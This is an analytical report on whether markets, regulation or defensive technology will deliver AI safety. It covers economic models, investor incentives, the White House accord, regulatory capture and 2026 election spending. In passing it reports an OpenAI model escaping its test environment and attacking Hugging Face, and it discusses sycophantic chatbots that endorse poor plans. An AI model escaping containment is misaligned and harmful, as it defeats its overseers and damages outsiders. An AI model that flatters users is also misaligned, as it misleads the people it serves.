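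Gans objects to the assumption that society learns about harm simply by waiting. If people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption also slows learning. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. Using it everywhere in the first period produces an expected loss of 0.2. But that use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and there is a 60% chance that it is safe and can be kept for the second period. With second-period gains discounted by 10%, that chance is worth 0.54, which outweighs the first-period loss, so full adoption is worthwhile. If adoption cannot be reversed, the same technology is not worth adopting, because a harmful version would keep doing damage. Gans accepts that caution makes sense in such cases.

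Both ways of learning seem to apply to AI, depending on the harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same as more reliable models on standard tests. Standard laboratory tests alone would have missed this problem, but developers can withdraw a model once they find that it gives bad advice. Waiting for harm to occur would be an unacceptable way to learn whether a model can help a terrorist start an epidemic.

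In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from using a technology and from waiting. They consider a firm that doesn't bear all the harm it might cause and may know more about its technology than the regulator does. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The firm remains free to go more slowly. The proof assumes that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and that the firm cannot exceed the cap. Both assumptions are doubtful for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run.

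## The view that customers and investors pay for safety

Much of the harm an AI system can do falls on the company that bought it. If a travel agency's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can cancel her booking for free, the agency must refund her or argue with her, and may lose her business either way. The agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, or move to a supplier that sells one. On this view, developers already have a good commercial reason to do safety work, at least on the harms their customers care about. Dario Amodei made this argument to Fortune in 2025, saying that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

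Customers can make a safeguard profitable even if few of them care about safety. The $20 million safeguard in the earlier example would be worth buying if it brought the developer another $17.5 million of profit. Anthropic took in $35 billion in the year to September 2026, and Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg figure of 11% for its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter. At that margin, earning $17.5 million of profit takes about $159 million of sales, less than half a per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The safeguard would therefore pay for itself if one in two hundred customers, with average spending, stayed because of it. But those customers would have to know that the safeguard existed and worked.

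Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its brand, business and results could suffer if it fails to manage safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning is weak evidence that customers and investors pay for safety, because companies that sell shares list almost every risk their lawyers can think of.

### The race to the top

Anthropic also claims that a careful developer can change how its rivals behave. Its web page *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes a "race to the top" in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems", and adds that "the market agrees" about the importance of reliable and secure systems. City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety* reports that Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, called for such a race to prepare for more powerful systems.

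The race is supposed to start when one developer adopts a higher standard and still sells a competitive product. Customers and researchers who value the standard move to that developer, and its rivals lose business and staff until they match it. The leader can then raise the standard again. This works only if outsiders can see the standard and meeting it doesn't slow the product down much.

*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong, accepts part of the argument. When customers complain that a model is untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and a rival with the same fault then has to fix its own. But the post objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. Anthropic often cites its safety framework, a published set of commitments on managing dangerous capabilities, as proof that a race to the top works. Meta published its own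 framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which is a long time in this market. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so most of the products on sale may change two or three times while a standard spreads.

It is also unclear how much of the spread Anthropic caused. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that developers may have adopted similar frameworks because they faced the same pressure from regulators. Practices that no regulator had asked for would be better evidence of a race, especially if rivals copied them soon after losing customers to the developer that introduced them.

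Anthropic's conduct suggests that customers will reward safety only up to a point. The company told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. Early in 2026 it also loosened its promise to delay dangerous models, and it now expects to delay one only while it believes it has a significant lead, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026). If Anthropic expected enough customers to reward a long delay, it would have had less reason to add that condition. The race to the top is more plausible for safeguards that delay a developer by a few weeks than for those that might make it lose its place in the market.

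### A model of firms that pay for fewer accidents

Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at the INSAIT institute of Sofia University, works out what paying customers do for safety in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider sells access to an AI system to several firms, which compete for the same consumers. The system lowers the firms' production costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice. An accident costs the firm that deployed the system some of its reputation, or a penalty, while the provider loses nothing directly. Events then follow in four stages:

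1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the system.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and prices settle where consumers buy all of it.

Everyone in the model anticipates the later stages, so Tsoy starts with the last stage and works backward. The provider can decide how much to invest only after working out the fee a safer system would bring, which depends on what the firms expect to earn from that system.

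Before the access fee, a firm's cost of producing one unit is

*a* + *b*/*n*^β

Here *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained system, including any accidents that training can't prevent, and *n* is the effective amount of safety training data. The parameter *b* is how much a lack of training adds to the cost, and β is how quickly extra data reduces that added cost. Costs are measured relative to the highest price any consumer would pay. If a firm adds *k* examples of its own and the provider has used *g* examples, then *n* = *k* + *g*^ρ, where ρ is less than one because the provider's general data suits each firm's task less well. With ρ = 0.5, ten thousand of the provider's examples are worth a hundred of the firm's.

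Suppose *b* is 0.3 and β is 0.5. The avoidable safety cost is 0.3/10, or 0.03, with 100 effective examples and 0.3/20, or 0.015, with 400. Another fourfold increase, to 1,600, lowers it to 0.0075. The first increase adds 300 examples and lowers the cost by 0.015, while the second adds 1,200 and lowers it by half as much. On average, then, each example in the second batch lowers the cost by an eighth as much as one in the first.

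A firm keeps adding data until the last example costs as much as it saves. If an example costs λ, and *A* measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its unit cost, the firm stops at

*n* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

With β = 0.5, a firm that now uses 100 examples would use 400 only if eight times as much profit were at stake. Doubling *b*, for example by doubling the penalty for each accident, would lead it to use about 59% more data and prevent about a fifth of the avoidable accidents. Customers push firms towards safety in this model, but firms respond less as their systems improve.

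In one respect, competition strengthens the incentive to invest in safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain to the firm but only a transfer within the industry, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. By Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, a cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the whole industry. Each firm then uses about 76% more safety data than the level that maximises combined profit.

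That comparison makes the market look better than it should, because an industry that maximises its profit ignores what consumers gain from cheaper goods. Tsoy's other measure, *market welfare*, includes this gain, and by it the same five firms invest nearly 5% too little. If their products were more similar, they would invest too much. But market welfare omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, such as the distress of someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix and finds that firms should usually do more safety training if it can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise, it may be better for them to produce less.

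Even in this model, more competition can reduce safety. Going from two firms to five, with everything else unchanged, cuts each firm's chosen level of safety data by 22%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from a lower unit cost. With many more firms, the provider's own training takes over, since one investment then serves many paying customers. These results concern competition among the firms that buy AI. Tsoy expects several providers to invest as one would if firms can't easily switch between them, but he only sketches that case.

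The provider may invest too little in safety training because it has to share the benefit. Each firm bargains over the fee after the provider has paid for the training, and keeps part of the saving. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider collects half of the saving. With ρ = 0.5, and while firms still do some training of their own, the provider then uses only a quarter of the data that it and the firms would choose together. The firms would be better off paying the provider to do more, but they negotiate separately, so none has reason to pay for training that also helps its rivals.

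The provider's shortfall does not necessarily make the final product more dangerous. As long as firms add their own training, they bring the total to the same level regardless of how much the provider did, but five firms then pay separately for work the provider could have done once. If the firms add nothing, the shortfall makes the product more dangerous for consumers. Tsoy finds that a moderate minimum standard for the provider would raise the industry's combined profit while firms are still adding to its training, but that a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

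Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk and covers only lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. A firm that serves thousands of consumers a day can measure such errors. Nobody has enough experience of AI-assisted epidemics to estimate *b* for them, and most of the damage would fall on people who are not the firm's customers. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect fewer routine errors, such as wrong answers about cancelled bookings, but it doesn't show that customers will pay to prevent a pandemic.

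### Companies that sell safety

Investors have put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in June 2024 solely to build a safe AI system more capable than people. The Economist put SSI's total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Singh's (2026) *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* That total is about 24 times the assumed annual cost of the whole safety field. The $5 billion figure comes from Bloomberg, and the companies didn't disclose the size of Nvidia's stake, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*.

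Counting all $8 billion as safety spending would be a mistake, because SSI plans to spend much of it on building a more capable system. The company had no product in July 2026 and expected Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Its research aims at what it calls "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". If the research succeeds, the same training run would make the system powerful and keep it under control, so an outsider could hardly split the spending between capability and safety.

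Nvidia also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and the deal helps Nvidia compete with Google as a chip supplier, as The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* explains. Nvidia and SSI will work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms. Nvidia looked at SSI's closely guarded research before investing, so it presumably thought the ideas were good, but it could have thought so without expecting anyone to pay extra for safety.

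SSI shows that investors will support a company that delays sales in the name of safety. Sutskever said he would release no intermediate products and would keep short-term commercial pressure out of the work, according to *Nvidia spent $5 billion on Ilya Sutskever, the father of GPT* (Yu, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. Yet investors have been just as patient with companies that have other aims. In two years, researchers founded 29 independent laboratories of this kind, which raised a total of $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Thinking Machines Lab, whose stated purpose is to build AI that extends human will and judgement, raised $2 billion. A famous founder and a new research idea may explain these investments better than demand for safety.

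The work of smaller organisations is easier to classify. Conjecture, a start-up, has studied an architecture that limits what an AI system can do and makes it reason in ways that people can follow. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence wants safety mechanisms with guarantees that engineers can analyse before release, but it is a nonprofit, so its existence is weak evidence of what customers will buy.

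Companies that use AI have also begun to help make security tools. In July 2026 Nvidia announced an alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others to build and share open-source tools for AI safety. Its founding members include Cisco and Cloudflare, which sell network security, and Siemens and DoorDash, which have other businesses to protect. Yu describes the alliance as a direct response to an incident earlier that month, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join. The alliance is evidence that some firms want protection enough to help produce it. But because the tools are free, start-ups may find it harder to charge for similar ones.

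A bank or hospital cannot inspect how a developer trained its model, a problem that a market for independent assurance would address. The buyer might pay an outside tester or insist that the developer pay one, though a tester who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Buyers may also wait for someone else to pay for a test and publish the result.

Even an honest tester can offer only limited assurance. If a tester runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would produce about a thousand failures in a million conversations. A bank may accept that many wrong answers about its opening hours. To rule out a failure that occurs once in a billion uses, the tester would need about three billion trials without a failure, and the trials would have to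 resemble real use. Independent testing can therefore support a market for everyday reliability much more easily than a market for preventing rare disasters.

### Harms that buyers notice

Customers will quickly notice if an AI agent deletes the wrong files, but they may miss harms that build up slowly. Someone who gradually loses the habit of working things out for himself, for example, may still be satisfied with the product. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are not yet fully understood, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The company adds that children may be especially vulnerable and that some capabilities may be discovered only after release.

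Buyers may even prefer a harmful feature, such as flattery, which can make a chatbot pleasant to talk to while it encourages a bad decision. The prospectus describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home then ask for it at work. If those users prefer flattery, they will recommend assistants that flatter, and an employer who follows their advice may not notice the problem until the assistant has approved a poor plan.

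The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test of what customers punish. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic nevertheless struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, which Mowshowitz attributes to customers disliking several Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%. OpenAI might have done even better without the attack, so the attack's effect on its business is unknown. But customers evidently responded strongly to model quality, and their response to the attack wasn't large enough to prevent OpenAI from gaining on a rival known for caution. The immediate victim was Hugging Face, the kind of outsider that customers have least reason to pay to protect.

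Prices give the view more support. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic's customers therefore paid roughly twice as much per unit of text as other customers did on average, or more. Some of that premium may well be for reliability, but it may also be for capability, and the two are hard to separate without comparing equally capable models that differ in safety. The rapid growth of open models suggests that customers choose the cheaper product for many tasks, even though anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards.

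Investors have weaker reasons than customers to pay for protection against the worst outcomes. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic wants shareholders' money for a race towards AI that acts more independently, even though it admits that safety might not keep up. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the filing. If he is right, Anthropic's management probably believes that shareholders would see such costs as a drawback. He also notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who fears bankruptcy can buy the bonds instead of the shares, but neither pays him for making extinction less likely.

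### Safety scores that rise with capability

Customers who want to pay for safety need a way to compare models, and developers often offer scores on standard tests. Safetywashing means presenting general progress in capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined each model's results on capability tests into a single score and checked how closely the model's safety results followed it. Results on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and to the amount of computing power used in training.

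A model that knows more gives fewer false answers, so its score on truthfulness tests can improve even if nobody has done any safety work. Scores on tests of alignment, and of resistance to a fixed set of hostile prompts, also rose with capability. Scores on tests of bias, of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, and of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a much weaker connection to capability. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and of knowledge useful for making weapons.

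These results partly support the view that markets provide safety. If truthfulness comes with capability, customers who pay for better models also get more truthful ones. But customers are unlikely to pay much for models that are less sycophantic or that refuse to help with weapons, because flattery pleases the buyer and weapons injure other people. Ordinary competition seems to improve the safety properties that need the least help and to make some of the others worse.

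The study compared models available by 2024, so its exact correlations may not hold for the agents of 2026. A correlation also doesn't show that safety work is useless, since such work may also raise scores. Later evidence still suggests problems with relying on standard tests, which also missed the errors of the models trained to sound warm. In the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as more capable found a way out of OpenAI's test environment. This fits the older finding that dangerous abilities grow with general ones.

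A buyer can better judge a developer's safety work by comparing its model with others of similar capability. Suppose models at a certain level average 80% on a safety test and one of them scores 86%. The extra six points may reflect its developer's safety work, whereas most of the 80% may have come with capability. If a newer, more capable model also scores 86% but its peers average 88%, that score would give customers no reason to pay its developer extra for safety.

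## The view that safety rules cost more than they prevent

If customers won't pay to prevent the worst harms, a government could make developers prevent them. But safety rules also have drawbacks, and President Donald Trump, many technology investors and many advocates of open-weight models think the drawbacks are too great. They argue that delaying AI delays growth and medical cures, that a country loses its lead to a rival if it slows down, and that safety rules protect the companies already at the top. Few of them claim that AI is harmless. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the data company Palantir, said people can work out how to scale AI safely, partly through open models. Others who share his optimism, including Trump, expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to keep companies careful.

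This view can be right even where markets supply too little safety. The $20 million safeguard in the earlier example prevented $50 million of expected harm. If a rule requiring it also delayed a useful product by a month, and customers lost $60 million as a result, the rule would cost society more than it saved.

### What a society loses by waiting

If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 7% smaller than without the delay, for as long as the faster growth lasted. For the United States at its present size, that is about $2 trillion a year. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, each year of delay would mean about 40 million more deaths in a world of eight billion people. A safety rule that caused such a delay would have to prevent enormous harm to be justified.

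Extinction would be enormous enough. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of it a society should accept in return for rapid growth. The 2023 working paper, Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the full calculation. A society can carry on growing at 2% a year, or it can adopt an AI technology that raises growth to 10% but may kill everyone at once. If *U* is the total satisfaction that people get from their lives, with later years counting for less and death counting as zero, the highest acceptable risk is

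δ* = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI)

The answer depends mostly on how much satisfaction extra consumption brings to people who are already well off. If the average American's present satisfaction is 6, then with logarithmic utility every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7, without limit. Economists often assume stronger risk aversion, under which extra consumption loses its value faster. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and satisfaction never exceeds 7. The average American would then already have six-sevenths of the possible satisfaction and shouldn't risk much to get the rest.

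With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the total over all future years is 325 units without AI and about 342 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the total to only 350 units and the acceptable risk to 7.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, which raises the total to 458 units and the acceptable risk to 29%. Longer life adds far more satisfaction than higher consumption because the extra years aren't subject to the same upper limit. The table gives Jones's results for three degrees of risk aversion.

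| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises the findings as a 33% risk under logarithmic utility, "2% or less" under stronger risk aversion, and 25% if AI halves mortality. The "2% or less" figure is loose, since the working paper gives 4.9% for a risk-aversion coefficient of 2.

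The 33% comes from a simpler version of the model, in which the danger lasts as long as society uses AI to grow. Society should stop using AI once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the annual risk. A year of life is now worth about six years of consumption to the average American. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the ratio is 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction reaches 33%. With a coefficient of 2, it takes four and a half years, and the chance of extinction is 4%.

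If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should stop at once, even under logarithmic utility. A difference of one percentage point in a number nobody can measure therefore changes the model's optimal policy from four decades of rapid growth to none. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". His 10% growth rate is also deliberately optimistic, as the American economy has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years.

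People will disagree about the gamble even if they agree on the risk. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the average American should refuse a 2% annual risk, but someone who consumes half as much should accept it for a while, because extra income would improve her life more. Jones suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. If he is right, the people who run AI companies would choose a faster pace than most other citizens want, and everyone would bear the risk.

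All these figures compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, whereas most safety rules would only delay it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can go no lower. His formulas can also be used to calculate how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 10%, the coefficient is 2 and AI would halve mortality. Adopting AI now is then better than never adopting it. But waiting a year is better still if safety work in that year lowers the risk to about 9.5%, as is waiting ten years if the risk falls to about 5%. This is because half a percentage point of extinction risk represents 40 million expected deaths, about as many as a year's delay would cause.

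This calculation gives opponents of a slowdown a serious argument. Someone who thinks the total risk is 1% shouldn't wait more than about a year and a half, even if waiting would eliminate the risk. Someone who thinks it is 10% might reasonably wait for years, if the safety work succeeds. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds pauses to Jones's model and, after a correction to its code, also finds that some pauses are worthwhile.

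The estimate of 40 million lives also assumes that a delay would postpone every medical benefit. A rule that slowed only the training of the most powerful general models would still let researchers use existing models to look for drugs. Jones mentions focusing on narrower systems, such as those for medical research, as one possible way to reduce the danger. The number of lives lost because of such a rule would depend on how many cures need a more powerful general model, which his calculation doesn't cover.

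### A lead that a pause might lose

In September 2026, Trump repeated that he would not slow AI down, writing, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The argument behind the slogan is that if American companies stopped and a foreign rival continued, the dangerous system would still be built, and the rival would control it.

Suppose an advanced system would bring a 4% risk of catastrophe if an American company built it first and a 6% risk if a less careful rival did. If the rival has a 20% chance of being first, the overall risk is 4.4%. Slower American development might cut the American risk to 2% but raise the rival's chance of being first to 50%. The overall risk would then fall to 4%, so slowing down would be worthwhile. If the rival's chance rose to 70% instead, the overall risk would rise to 4.8%. These invented numbers leave out the military and economic power that the winner might gain. That power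 makes slowing down less attractive to anyone who fears how the rival would use it.

The length of the lead therefore matters. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a September 2026 Mozilla report that put closed American models just over four months ahead in capability of their open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese. A nine-month pause by American companies alone would last more than twice as long as that lead, while two weeks of extra testing would use up only about an eighth of it, so the argument is much stronger against long pauses than against safety testing in general. It also assumes that China is racing and would not slow down in return, which is a separate dispute.

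Investors have a similar fear about rival companies. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion scaling AI over five years. Frontier developers have to earn a profit on their share of that money, which is hard if customers leave for a competitor while they wait.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has accepted some safety measures as long as they don't slow development. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting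 with Trump but didn't sign.

Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from breaking into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
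3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and oversees repairs.

The accord names no common auditor and no testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

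On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" for its board committee to meet to review compliance.

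The accord is therefore more than a signing ceremony, and outsiders can check whether companies meet its dates. It places little burden on the companies, which is an advantage for people who worry about delay. But a company can set itself undemanding standards and still meet every date, and the accord doesn't require it to hold back a model that its auditor thinks is dangerous. A company that dropped a control because it had become expensive would risk embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later, but would face no penalty under the accord itself.

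### Rules that protect incumbents

Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. A company can do this by supporting rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. A $5 million safety audit would take about 0.01% of Anthropic's $35 billion in annual revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. A big company might therefore welcome an audit requirement even if it made nobody safer.

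Critics suspect that American AI companies are calling for slower development because they face competition from cheaper open-weight models. In July 2026, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it "very suspicious timing" that American companies called for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, warns against letting companies form "a safety cartel".

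Von Thun believes that many of the companies' views on safety are sincere, and Loke thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial worries. Von Thun also wants to keep regulation, and points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. His complaint is about who decides what counts as safe. That is a reason for a public authority to write and enforce the rules, but not much of a reason to have no rules.

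A company can also have a better reason to want common rules. Suppose a safeguard delays every new model by a month. A developer that adopted it alone might lose $100 million in sales to faster rivals. If every developer had to wait, it might lose only $10 million. The developer could then support a rule requiring the safeguard because the rule would remove the pressure to skip it. A common rule would also reduce the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic warned its investors about.

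That warning also applies to the accusation of regulatory capture. A company that already pays for safeguards gains when its rivals have to pay too, whether it wants to protect the public or its profits. Outsiders can learn more about its motives from the design of the rule it supports. A rule that exempts small developers and imposes its heaviest duties on the most powerful models is hard to explain as an attack on start-ups. A licence that requires companies to meet standards that today's leading companies wrote is much more suspicious.

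A rule with neutral wording can still affect open-weight models more than others. If a regulator orders the withdrawal of a dangerous model, OpenAI can switch off a model it hosts, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A rule requiring developers to withdraw dangerous models might therefore effectively ban powerful open ones. Advocates of open models say this would take away cheaper systems that customers can run on their own computers, adapt to their own tasks and use without depending on one supplier.

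But the rule treats open models differently because they carry a different risk. Third parties distribute "abliterated" versions, which no longer refuse harmful requests. Some advocates say these versions help security researchers understand how AI behaves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that she found the claim plausible but thought the potential for misuse outweighed the benefit. The danger exists even though American companies have a commercial reason to point it out.

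Opponents of safety rules have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if development continues quickly, and venture capitalists earn more if start-ups don't have to pay for compliance. Suspicion of either side's motives is a good reason to have someone without a stake in the result estimate a rule's costs and the harm it prevents, but it can't settle which is greater.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

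The safety side narrowly outspent its main opponent in the 2026 midterm elections. Public First, which supports candidates who favour stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates funded it. Leading the Future, which supports light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

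Safety donors also gave through other channels. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in mid-October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million during the election cycle. Some of the donors were researchers at AI companies and safety organisations. Guardrails Alliance, a group supported by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. Adding these sums to Public First's total could count some of the money twice.

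Some donors' personal totals are larger but less informative, because they include money for other causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investors behind Andreessen Horowitz, gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Andreessen and Horowitz, for example, also invest in cryptocurrency, and the crypto industry ran its own large campaign.

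The clearest contest between the two sides was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Bores lost, but the victory cost Leading the Future donations. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

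When NDTV Profit published its figures, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 general election candidates had won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much either side's spending influenced the results. The group's best-known failure was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost though Trump had carried the state by 18 points. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting her, or $4.8 million including spending by a closely linked committee.

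White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had results by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI committees had backed the loser in nine of them, and had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. White combined the two industries, so her figures don't show how AI money did on its own. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of the losing candidates might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

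In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. But people can oppose data centres without supporting safety testing. A town that keeps one out may avoid noise and higher electricity bills, but the developer can train the same model elsewhere. The results suggest that candidates now run some risk by siding with the industry. They don't show whether safety rules do more good than harm, since voters didn't have to weigh economic growth or medical cures against any particular rule.

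Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Opponents of regulation still have an advantage in Congress because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop them, and Trump can veto a bill that passes. Safety groups have also resisted legislation. The Great American AI Act would have set federal rules for frontier models but overridden many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against one of the bill's sponsors. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks the bill would probably have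 failed anyway, but worries that such campaigns teach politicians not to propose compromises on AI safety.

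## The view that AI should be put to defensive use first

A society can also reduce the danger from AI without slowing AI down, by using AI to protect whatever AI threatens. Once a bank repairs a flaw in its software, no one can exploit that flaw, including criminals whose models are beyond the reach of the law. People who hold this view mostly accept that delaying AI has significant drawbacks. But they don't expect the market to pay for all the protection society needs, so they want governments, charities and developers to fund more of it.

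The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development* in 2002. It means speeding up protective technologies, and slowing dangerous ones where possible, so that the protection arrives first. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software and systems that clean indoor air. He prefers those that don't give more power to a single company or government.

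Restrictions on AI tend to become less effective over time. The US National Academies expect limits on access to models and chips to help temporarily, but to stop working once similar abilities spread through open-weight models. They conclude that long-term security will depend "less on restricting access and more on improving resilience". Repairs to software flaws last, and a country can make them without waiting for a treaty. Much of this defensive work would also be useful if AI proved less dangerous than people fear, because criminals already attack hospitals and new diseases already appear.

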